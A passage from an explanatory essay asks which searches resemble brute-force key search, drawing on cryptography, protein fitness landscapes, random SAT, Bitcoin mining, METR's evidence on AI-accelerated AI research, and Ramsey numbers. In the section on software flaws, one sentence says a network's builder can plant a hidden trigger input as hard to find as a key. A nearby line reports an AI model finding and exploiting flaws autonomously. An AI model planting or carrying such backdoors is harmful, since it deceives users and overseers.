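The new method starts from polynomials instead of the older technique. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit version. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). We can multiply A by the c differences P_j − zP_(j+1) instead, where z is the polynomials' variable. If we shift the results by suitable powers of z and add them, nearly everything cancels, leaving

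$$AP_1 - z^c AP_{c+1}.$$

When c is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap, so we can read off AP₁ and work out the other products from it. There is even a gap between the two terms, with room for part of one more product. In all, c multiplications yield c + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables and converting the result to matrices gives any exponent above

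$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log(1+3/(c-1))}{\log(1+2/c)}.$$

With c = 10, the exponent is 2.367, already below the August record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm. Like universal search, these algorithms are useless in practice because their constant factors are enormous.

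On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. The proof shows that a faster algorithm could repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all items in a list are different, until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Chris Umans: "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful."

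The proof also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. For 4 × 4 matrices, this rounds up to 12, so it doesn't rule out algorithms that use far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48. The exponent, however, is already settled, so no search can improve it.

### The shortest program

Universal search grew out of work on information. Levin recalls being excited by the definition of a string's complexity that Andrey Kolmogorov and Ray Solomonoff had found independently. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The time-bounded version, K^t, is the length of the shortest program that does so within a time limit t, which depends on the string's length. A string of a million zeros has a very low K^t, while a string recording a million coin tosses almost always has a K^t of about a million bits.

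Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Secure private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible exactly when one-way functions exist. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) explains that "mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong for at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

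If K^t is hard to compute, a one-way function can be built from a function that takes a program, runs it for t steps and returns the program's length and output. Anyone who could reverse this second function could look for a 1-bit program that outputs a given string, then a 2-bit one, and so on, and the first length that works would be the string's K^t. So if K^t is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse at least some of the time, and cryptographers know how to turn such a function into a fully one-way one.

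For the other direction, Liu and Pass use pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The generator and seed together give a short description of the string, so an algorithm that computed K^t could tell it from coin tosses. The full proof needs a special generator, because an ordinary one produces such a tiny fraction of all strings that an algorithm could be wrong about all of its outputs and still be right about nearly all strings.

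For example, if someone uses AES to encrypt a gigabyte of numbers counting up from zero, the result looks like noise. The shortest program that outputs it is almost certainly a small one containing AES and the 128-bit key, so finding that program means finding the key. The theorem doesn't prove that finding the key is hard, since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

Most programming tasks don't require the shortest program, and tests can show which parts of a failed program work. However, accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a search easy. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites work that ties one-way functions to the difficulty of approximating Kolmogorov complexity for strings from some sources. The origin of the task also matters, because people usually want programs that resemble ones they have already written, and a language model trained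 on those assigns short codes to similar programs. The model can write out AES for the same reason, but it has no basis for ranking one properly generated key above another.

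## Can the effective size of a search be measured in advance?

Researchers usually learn the effective size of a search by running it. A chess program's effective branching factor, for example, is calculated from the number of positions it visited. A laboratory deciding whether to begin a search, though, needs an estimate beforehand. Computer scientists and biologists have proposed many measures of difficulty, but most require information that only a finished search provides.

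### Bits saved and optimisation power

The simplest measure compares the nominal size N with the number of evaluations E that a solver used:

$$\text{bits saved} = \log_2 (N/E).$$

In the guessing game with 1,000 numbers, repeatedly halving the range finds the number in about nine guesses, which saves log₂(1,000/9), or 6.8 bits. Exhaustive search for a key saves one bit, because on average it finds the key after trying half the possible keys.

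This figure combines the effects of good guidance and an abundance of answers. The docking library for the dopamine receptor D4 held 138 million molecules, and chemists needed about four tests to find a binder among the top-scoring ones, a saving of 25 bits. Testing molecules at random would have taken about 305 tests, so about 19 of the 25 bits come from the large number of binders and only six from docking. The saving also depends on what counts as an evaluation. The program docked every molecule in the library, so there is no saving if each docking counts as one.

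Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures the quality of the result instead of the effort. If a fraction p of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is

$$-\log_2 p.$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so p is 1/4 and the optimisation power is two bits.

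A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Recovering an AES-128 key counts as 128 bits whether the codebreaker found a brilliant attack or tried keys for billions of years. Another commenter pointed out that climbing a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many, even if both summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that the measure isn't meant to describe effort, because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another.

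Subtracting log₂ E from the optimisation power gives a fairer measure of guidance. A D4 binder is a one-in-305 outcome, worth 8.3 bits. Four tests account for two of those bits, so docking contributed about six. But this calculation requires p, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems.

### Scores that point towards the answer

A landscape consists of candidates, their scores and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. In the two small landscapes below, the candidates are the 16 strings of four bits, and neighbours differ in one bit. In the counting landscape, a string's score is its number of ones. In the needle landscape, 1111 scores 1 and every other string scores 0.

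| Number of ones | Strings | Distance from 1111 | Counting score | Needle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The bit-by-bit method that would break a badly designed cipher solves the counting landscape in five evaluations. The needle landscape takes 8.5 on average.

Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, propose a number that captures this difference. It is the correlation between each candidate's score f and its distance d from the best candidate:

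$$r = \frac{\text{average of } (f-\bar f)(d-\bar d)}{s_f\, s_d},$$

where bars mark averages and s stands for standard deviation. A value near −1 means that scores rise steadily as the solver approaches the answer.

In the counting landscape, f is always 4 − d, so r is exactly −1. In the needle landscape, the average score is 1/16 and the average distance is 2. The numerator is −1/8, the standard deviation of the scores is √15/16 and that of the distances is 1, which gives

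$$r = -\frac{1/8}{\sqrt{15}/16} = -\frac{2}{\sqrt{15}} \approx -0.52.$$

This correlation comes entirely from the needle, so it isn't a useful hint. The other 15 strings all score 0, so without the needle the correlation is undefined. For n bits, the correlation is −√n/√(2^n − 1), which is about −0.004 for 20 bits and about −6 × 10^-19 for 128.

Jones and Forrest studied problems whose best answer was already known. They found that the correlation between candidates' scores and their distances from that answer often predicted how well genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine strings, would do. A solver facing a new problem doesn't know the best answer, so it can't calculate these distances.

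The correlation also depends on how one encodes the candidates. Suppose the task is to find the number 8 among the numbers 0 to 15, and each number x scores −|x − 8|. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these adjacent numbers differ in all four bits. The correlation is only −0.11, and a solver that flips one bit at a time can get stuck at 7. In Gray code, adjacent numbers differ in a single bit. The scores stay the same, but the correlation strengthens to −0.53 and the solver can no longer get stuck there.

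### Counting peaks

A peak, or local optimum, is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours. A solver that accepts only improvements stops at the first peak it reaches, so many researchers treat the number of peaks as a measure of difficulty.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model produces landscapes with anything from one peak to an enormous number. Here N is the number of bits, so the nominal size is 2^N. Each bit adds a random amount to the score, and that amount depends on the bit itself and on K others. If K is 0, each bit has a best setting of its own and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any bit changes every contribution, so the scores of different strings are unrelated, as in the random energy model of protein folding. A string is then a peak if it beats its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is

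$$\frac{2^N}{N+1},$$

or 3.2 for four bits. Buzas and Dinitz (2021), in *An analysis of NK landscapes*, derive a formula for the cases in between, and the table includes their figures for K = 4.

| Bits | Peaks, K = 0 | Peaks, K = 4 | Peaks, K = N − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 121 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 1 | 599 | 49,932 |

Buzas and Dinitz warn that peak counts are an imperfect guide. The needle landscape has only one peak, like the counting landscape, but a solver can find the needle's peak only by guessing.

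The opposite error is just as large. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, simulated a landscape with 69,578,335,677,472 peaks, using 256 bits in a ring, each interacting with the next one (K = 1). But some bits have a setting that is better whatever their neighbours do, and these bits divide the ring into short segments that a solver can optimise separately. A solver that knows the individual contributions can find the highest peak by working around the ring, with about 2,000 additions. The peaks were also clustered. A typical peak differed from the highest one in only 40 to 75 places, whereas two random strings of 256 bits differ in 128 on average.

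### Two landscapes measured almost completely

Biologists can now measure every variant of a small part of a protein. In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) varied four amino acids in GB1, a bacterial protein fragment that sticks to antibodies. There are 160,000 (20^4) variants. They measured how well about 93 per cent of them folded and bound, and estimated the rest with a statistical model.

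Only 2.4 per cent of the variants were fitter than the natural protein, so beating it takes 5.4 bits of optimisation power. *How far can you go?* (2026) reports that the best variant was nearly nine times as fit as the natural protein, and that each of the top 15 differs from it at all four positions.

GB1 has 30 peaks. It has 160,000 variants with 76 neighbours each, so random scores would have produced about 160,000/77, or 2,078, peaks. Fifteen of the 30 peaks are better than the natural protein, and a solver that always takes the best available step reaches one of those 15 from 99 per cent of starting points.

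The direct routes are often blocked. Four changes can happen in 24 different orders, but in the 29 cases that Wu and colleagues examined, only one to 12 of those orders improved the protein at every step. A protein could also take a detour, for instance by switching to a third amino acid at one position and replacing it later. Allowing such detours raised the share of variants with an uphill route to all 15 good peaks from 34 to 93 per cent.

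The second landscape is more rugged. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) varied nine DNA letters in folA, an E. coli gene, and grew the bacteria in an antibiotic that attacks the gene's product. They measured 99.7 per cent of the 262,144 possible variants. About 93 per cent of the variants barely worked, and the landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as they would expect from random scores. Only 74 of the peaks were high.

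Yet 76.5 per cent of simulated populations reached a high peak, usually in five or six steps. The median high peak could be reached by uphill steps from 69 per cent of variants, while the median low peak could be reached from only 28 variants. The count of 514 peaks does not reflect this difference.

These percentages leave out roughly half the variants, most of which had no working neighbour, so a solver starting from one would have nothing to climb. Suppose a laboratory starts from random variants, tests all 27 neighbours at every step and starts again whenever it gets stuck. By a rough calculation that includes the omitted variants, it would need about 270 tests to reach a high peak. Blind trial would need about 3,500, so climbing reduces the search by nearly four bits. The real reduction is probably smaller, because blind trial would also find variants that are almost as good as a peak.

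Describing the gene differently changes how hard the search appears. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* compares five protein landscapes and places the folA enzyme among the easier ones, with relatively few peaks. The paper treats the enzyme as three amino acids instead of nine DNA letters, which gives each variant different neighbours.

### Estimating ruggedness before a search

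Peak counts for GB1 and folA required measuring nearly every variant, by which time the best one was already known. Towers, James and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution*, propose a much cheaper test. A laboratory takes a protein that works well, lets random mutations build up without selecting the best, and records how quickly the average fitness falls. After μ mutations per protein, the average is approximately

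$$F_\mu = C e^{-\rho\mu} + \bar f,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the whole landscape, C is the starting advantage over it and ρ measures ruggedness. In the NK model, ρ is about (K + 1)/N. With 20 bits and K = 4, ρ is 0.25, and a population keeps about 47 per cent of its advantage after three mutations. With K = 19, ρ is 1 and it keeps 5 per cent.

This test doesn't require knowing the best variant or sequencing any DNA. In simulations, Towers and colleagues used it to decide how strictly to select variants in each round, which generally worked better than using the same strategy everywhere. But on four real landscapes, including GB1, estimates from single starting points often disagreed with the value for the whole landscape. A landscape may be smooth near a given protein and rugged farther away.

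The test also needs a starting population that scores well above average. On a needle landscape, every population that lacks the needle scores 0 before and after mutation, so there is no decline to measure.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for search. Averaged over all possible landscapes, every solver that never repeats a candidate does equally well. Some people cite the theorem as a reason to doubt that any general method could do well across many landscapes.

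If there are four candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes. Whatever order a solver tests the candidates in, it finds its first 1 on the first trial in eight landscapes, on the second in four, on the third in two and on the fourth in one, and the remaining landscape contains no 1. A clever solver can't do better, because each untested candidate scores 1 in exactly half of the landscapes that fit the results so far.

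Learning from examples has the same limit. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if all ways of labelling the data are equally likely, every learner mislabels an unseen case with probability (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of possible labels (so half the time for yes-or-no questions).

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all landscapes are equally likely, which isn't true of real problems. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to give each 20-bit string a score of 0 or 1, and fewer than 2^1,000 of them have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Any scoring rule that somebody can write in a few lines therefore belongs to a tiny fraction of the possible rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems have a lot of structure in common and that neural networks are well suited to it. GB1, a natural landscape,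 has 30 measured peaks, far fewer than the 2,078 expected if all landscapes were equally likely.

A short description doesn't guarantee an easy search, though. A needle landscape has a description barely longer than the needle itself.

### Hard landscapes that nobody designed

Cipher designers make searches hard on purpose, but random puzzles can be hard without being designed that way. In random k-SAT, each condition rules out one setting of k variables. The random formulas that defeat resolution are the case k = 3. For large k, a random puzzle almost certainly has a solution below a threshold of about 2^k ln 2 conditions per variable, and almost certainly has none above it.

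With half as many conditions as the threshold allows, a puzzle with n variables has about 2^(n/2) solutions on average, but the known fast algorithms already fail with far fewer conditions than that. Researchers have proved that a method called survey propagation fails close to the threshold, at least for large k, although physicists once hoped it would work there (*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, 2024).

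Physicists also noticed that the solutions break into many small, widely separated clusters at about the density where fast algorithms stop working. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) points out that this clustering only suggested an explanation. A related property, the overlap gap, leads to a proof. Let R(x, y) be the overlap of two good solutions, such as the share of variables on which they agree. The landscape has an overlap gap if, for two constants ν₁ < ν₂, every pair of good solutions satisfies

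$$R(x,y) \le \nu_1 \quad \text{or} \quad R(x,y) \ge \nu_2.$$

With ν₁ = 0.6 and ν₂ = 0.9, for example, no two good solutions agree on 75 per cent of the variables.

Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, explains that such a gap defeats algorithms that are stable, meaning that a small change to the puzzle changes their answer only slightly. The argument uses a version of the gap that also covers solutions to different puzzles in a sequence:

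1. Start with a random puzzle and replace its conditions one at a time until it has become an unrelated puzzle.
2. A stable algorithm's answer moves only a little at each replacement.
3. The first and last puzzles are unrelated, so good answers to them have a low overlap.
4. Somewhere along the way, the algorithm's answer must have an overlap with its first answer that falls inside the gap. That answer can't be a good solution, so the algorithm fails on at least one of the puzzles.

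*The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) uses a refined version that compares several solutions at once. This version rules out a broad class of algorithms above about 4.9 × 2^k ln k/k conditions per variable. The best fast algorithm cited in the paper works up to about 2^k ln k/k. For k = 100, these formulas put the proven barrier at about 33 per cent of the threshold and the best algorithm's limit at about 7 per cent.

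An overlap gap is a true advance measure, because mathematicians can prove that a whole family of random puzzles has one without solving any of them. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) covers another such family, models of magnets with random interactions. But the proofs apply only to typical members of the family and to particular kinds of algorithm. Random XOR puzzles, in which each condition requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true, can also have an overlap gap, yet a solver that treats the conditions as linear equations finds a solution quickly. The gap doesn't stop this solver because its answer can change completely when one condition changes.

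### Structure that sampling cannot find

Sampling a search landscape can show that it has structure. If neighbouring candidates have similar scores far more often than they would by chance, a solver can use that pattern. Finding no such pattern in a sample is much weaker evidence that the landscape lacks structure, as the practical attack on 13 rounds of the cipher LEA showed.

Pseudorandom functions make this limit precise. A short random key s selects a function F_s that anyone holding the key can compute quickly. An efficient test T may ask for the function's value at any inputs it likes. The function is pseudorandom if

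$$\left|\Pr[T \text{ accepts } F_s] - \Pr[T \text{ accepts a random function}]\right|$$

is negligible for every such test. Now imagine an efficient survey that samples a landscape and certifies whether it lacks structure. It would have to certify nearly all random landscapes and reject every landscape that a short program generates. Such a survey would tell F_s from a random function, which is impossible if F_s is pseudorandom. Trying every possible key would expose the structure, but that is exhaustive search.

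Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, and nobody has proved that either exists. Pseudorandom functions also make it harder to prove that problems are hard. Many attempted proofs look for an easily checked property that random functions have and easily computed functions lack. Such a property would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, so the proof would break the generators cryptographers rely on. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) lists this "natural proofs" barrier among three known obstacles to proving that P and NP differ.

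Suppose somebody with a secret AES-128 key scores every 128-bit string by encrypting it and reading the result as a number. If AES is as good as cryptographers believe, any practical sample of this landscape looks like random noise. A random landscape of this size would have about 2.6 × 10^36 peaks and almost no correlation between a string's score and its distance from the best string. Without the key, finding the best string takes about 2^127 trials, as far as anyone knows. The key's owner can find it by decrypting a single block of 128 ones.

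## Which strategically important problems do resemble key search?

No practical survey can prove that a search lacks structure, so judging whether a problem resembles key search requires some knowledge of how it works. Five questions cover most of the differences between the easy and hard searches in chess, chemistry and mathematics.

1. Does a near miss score better than a random guess?
2. Can a solver check parts of an answer separately?
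3. Are there many acceptable answers?
4. Do solved instances help with new ones?
5. Did somebody build the instance to be hard?

For an AES key, the answers are no, no, no, no and yes.

### Why these five

If near misses score better than other wrong answers, a solver can improve a bad answer step by step, as a docking program does when it moves from one molecule to a similar one that scores better.

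Checking parts separately saves even more. Suppose an attacker could check each of the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key separately. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the whole key would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 trials. In general, splitting N candidates into k equal parts that a solver can check separately reduces the work from N to

$$k N^{1/k}.$$

The third question is about the share of candidates that work. An enormous number of inputs should give any particular SHA-256 output, but only about one input in 2^256 does, so having many answers doesn't make the search easier.

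When solved instances of a problem help with new ones, a solver can learn from them once and reuse what it learned many times. AlphaFold2, for example, learned from proteins whose structures experimenters had already determined. This doesn't work for AES keys if each one is generated at random, because a million recovered keys would not help find the next one.

The last question is where the problem came from. Cipher designers try to make the answers to the first four questions "no". Evolution did roughly the opposite with proteins. A designer's intention is by itself weak evidence that no shortcut exists, since many published ciphers have been broken, but it makes an obvious shortcut less likely.

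In the table, "no" means only that nobody is known to have found such help.

| Problem | Near miss helps? | Parts checkable? | Many answers? | Solved instances help? | Built to be hard? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key | No | No | No | No | Yes | Key search, as far as anyone knows |
| SHA-256 preimage | No | No | Yes, but far too rare | No | Yes | Equivalent to key search, as far as anyone knows |
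| HAWK key | Partly | Partly | A few | No | Yes | Hard by design, but with mathematical shortcuts |
| Playing chess or Go well | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only by opponents | Unlike key search |
| Solving chess | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Structured, but still too large |
| Molecule that binds to a protein | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes | No | Unlike key search |
| Folding a natural protein | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for prediction | No, the reverse | Unlike key search |
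| Designing a protein that binds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unlike key search |
| Enzyme for a new reaction | Perhaps not | Partly | Unknown | A little | No | Possibly like key search until a design shows some activity |
| Ground-state energy of a molecule | Yes | Usually | Yes, within a tolerance | Yes | No | Mostly unlike key search |
| Proving a typical theorem | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Unlike key search |
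| Writing a useful program | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unlike key search |
| Finding the shortest program | Rarely | No | Few | A little | Sometimes | Includes key search as a special case |
| Random k-SAT near its threshold | Up to a point | Only locally | Yes | No | No, hard by chance | Resists the known fast methods |

### The mixed cases

A problem can be unlike key search and still be infeasible. Chess has plenty of structure, but solving it would probably still require examining at least 10^22 positions. Faster computers and better pruning would both help, whereas only faster trials are known to help find an AES key.

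HAWK also partly resembles key search, but for a different reason. Its designers meant the search to be hard, but an attacker can improve a description of its lattice one block at a time.

The new enzyme is the least certain entry. If designs that are nearly right show no detectable activity, chemists face something like a needle landscape. However, a simulation might detect partial progress that the laboratory test misses, so inventing a better score can change the answer to the first question.

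Theorem-proving and ground-state problems also vary widely from one instance to another. Some theorems encode an AES key, and every known approximation may fail for some strongly correlated molecules. The table describes the instances that mathematicians and chemists usually care about.

### Bitcoin mining as a natural experiment

Bitcoin has been paying people to look for a shortcut since 2009, which bears on the worry that too few people have looked for one to the problems in the first two rows. A miner needs an input whose hash falls below a target, and at the difficulty of late November 2026 only about one hash in 6 × 10^23, or 2^79, does. D-Central's *ASICBoost Explained*, a page from a mining-equipment company, gives the reward for each block as 3.125 bitcoins. That is about 164,000 bitcoins a year before transaction fees, or $1.6 billion for every $10,000 that one bitcoin is worth.

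The best-known shortcut in Bitcoin mining, AsicBoost, gains about 20 per cent. SHA-256 processes the 80-byte summary of a block in two chunks, and stretches each chunk into a longer series of numbers before mixing it in. A miner can prepare several summaries that differ in the first chunk but share the second, stretch the second chunk once and reuse the result. Bitcoin Magazine's *Algorithmic Improvements Give Bitcoin Mining an AsicBoost* put the value of AsicBoost at $30 million a year for one of the biggest mining pools. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013) had earlier calculated that similar savings reduce the work in each trial from two runs of SHA-256's core routine to at most 1.86.

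Both methods reduce the work per trial but leave the number of trials unchanged. If the target became a thousand times harder to hit, a miner with AsicBoost would still need a thousand times as many hashes. Measured in bits, as in the previous section, AsicBoost saves about 0.3 out of 79.

This is good evidence, but a miner with a much better method would have good reason to hide it. Analysts infer the number of hashes from the difficulty, so a secret shortcut would look like extra machines, and a modest hidden advantage is possible. Nobody has published a large advantage found by an AI model either. Anthropic reports gains of less than a factor of ten over existing attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function.

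### Flaws in software

A program that reads a 1,000-byte file has 256^1000, or about 10^2408, possible inputs, and perhaps only a few kinds of input cause a failure that an attacker can use. Yet according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws by itself in almost every piece of software the company tried, including several major cryptographic libraries. AI models now find so many flaws that the people who check and repair them struggle to keep up.

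The five questions make this less surprising. Programmers write code to be understood and reused, so a solver can study it in parts. Code usually has many flaws, and programmers tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Hardly anyone tries to make an accidental flaw hard to find. Flaws in cryptographic libraries matter especially because they can let an attacker read messages without searching for the key.

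Defenders have a harder task than attackers, since one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. Testing can't cover 10^2408 inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever builds a neural network can also plant a flaw in it, a hidden trigger input that is as hard for others to find as a secret key.

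### The search for better AI methods

The search for better ways to build AI matters more for the pace of AI progress than any other search. The candidates are network designs, training methods and choices of data, and researchers check them by training a model. Even 50 yes-or-no choices allow 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations. Researchers don't try them all, because they can often test one change at a time on a small model and keep it if it helps.

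In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most direct evidence so far on how well this search is going. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

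The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so outsiders can't check the most important conclusion.

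Two weeks later, METR updated its measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

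The main counter-evidence is that ideas get harder to find. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's finding but estimates how much extra research effort it implies. Capabilities depend on training computation as well as on methods, so doubling overall progress without faster growth in computation means improving methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that

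$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}.$$

With the amount of computing fixed, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements have already been made. The model is rough, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup of about 12 times.

In a hypothetical case where each improvement takes 20 per cent more work than the last, a company that finds ten a year must increase its research effort 6.2-fold each year to keep up that pace. To keep finding 20 a year, it must increase its effort 38-fold each year. AI assistance may provide this growth for a while, but each further increase has to be larger.

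In some areas, ideas haven't become harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some recent progress came from methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made improvement easier. Davidson also considers the doubling strong evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments would not block faster progress from the start, though it could do so later. Some methods may work only in very large models, and small tests would miss them.

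Evidence from inside other companies is less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that task lengths extrapolated from METR's results at an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times those measured in real work at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

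Much of the difference may come from how easy the results are to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. Choosing a research direction gives slow and ambiguous feedback, so a solver gets less help from near misses than when speeding up a program.

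AI research doesn't resemble key search, even if its ideas are getting harder to find. Ideas can get harder to find only if researchers find the easy ones first, and in an unstructured search no candidate is easier to find than any other.

### Ramsey numbers

Finding exact Ramsey numbers remains hard even though nobody designed the search and its structure is obvious. R(5,5) is the smallest number of people that guarantees a group of five who all know each other or five who are all strangers to each other. Angeltveit (2026), in *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅ − e)*, gives the known range as 43 to 46.

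Among 43 people there are 903 pairs, each acquainted or not, so there are 2^903, or about 7 × 10^271, possible arrangements. A single arrangement with no five mutual acquaintances and no five mutual strangers would show that R(5,5) is more than 43. Proving that it equals 43 requires ruling out every arrangement. Arrangements that differ only in the people's names count as the same, but there are only 43!, or about 6 × 10^52, ways to reassign the names, so at least 10^219 different arrangements remain.

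A solver can also abandon a partial arrangement as soon as it contains a forbidden group. This has been enough to settle easier versions, in which a few pairs among the five "strangers" may know each other. The figures come from Angeltveit and *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (2026).

| Pairs of strangers required, out of ten | People needed |
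|---|---|
| 7 | 17 |
| 8 | 21 |
| 9 | 30 |
| 10 | 43 to 46 |

Angeltveit's proof for nine pairs used several purpose-built programs, including one that solves true-or-false puzzles. Requiring the tenth pair makes the search so much larger that the same approach hasn't worked.

Ideas have done better than larger searches on some related problems. *New bounds for Ramsey numbers involving graphs with a center* (2026) describes a way to build large arrangements from small ones. The method raised two lower bounds to 35, one from 33, which came from a randomized search, and the other from 34, which came from a search of symmetric arrangements. *Improved Explicit and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for r(5,t)* (2026) proves that the Ramsey number r(5,t), the number of people needed to guarantee five mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers, grows at least as fast as t^(7/4). That result applies only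 when t is very large, so it doesn't help with R(5,5).

Finding R(5,5) therefore looks more like proving the pigeonhole principle than like searching for an AES key. Checking every case is infeasible with known methods, but a short argument that covers them all may exist.

### When the data don't contain the answer

Search can't solve some problems because the available information doesn't determine the answer. One example is the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. Trying every key produces every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which is real. By contrast, an attacker with unlimited computing power could almost always find an AES-128 key from two blocks whose plaintext and ciphertext are known.

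Long-range weather forecasting has more in common with the one-time pad. Small errors in today's measurements grow until, after roughly two weeks, a forecast for a particular day is little better than the seasonal average. A forecaster could run a million simulations that all fit today's measurements, and some would produce rain in a certain town six weeks from now while others would not. Running more simulations would improve the estimate of the chance of rain, but it couldn't show which simulation was right.

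Measurement can supply missing information, if it can be done in time. A drug company can rank billions of molecules by how well they should bind to a protein. But if nobody knows whether blocking that protein helps patients, ranking another trillion won't answer that question, while a clinical trial might.

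## Does an enormous search space set a ceiling on capability?

The simplest argument that the size of a search space limits capability has two premises: a problem has N candidate answers, and N is more than any physical system could check. The conclusion is that no physical mind, however capable, can solve the problem.

An enormous search space doesn't by itself set a ceiling on capability. Suppose a company has 100 workers and 100 jobs, knows how much each worker would produce in each job, and wants the assignment with the highest total. A laptop can find the best assignment in a fraction of a second, even though there are 100!, or about 9 × 10^157, possibilities, far more than the 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe.

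It does this by ruling out all the worse assignments together. The program gives every worker and every job a number, chosen so that a worker's number plus a job's number is at least what that worker would produce in that job. The sum of all 200 numbers is then an upper limit on the total for any assignment. The program lowers the limit and improves its assignment until the assignment's total equals the limit. This takes roughly n³ steps for n workers, or about a million here.

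### The missing premise

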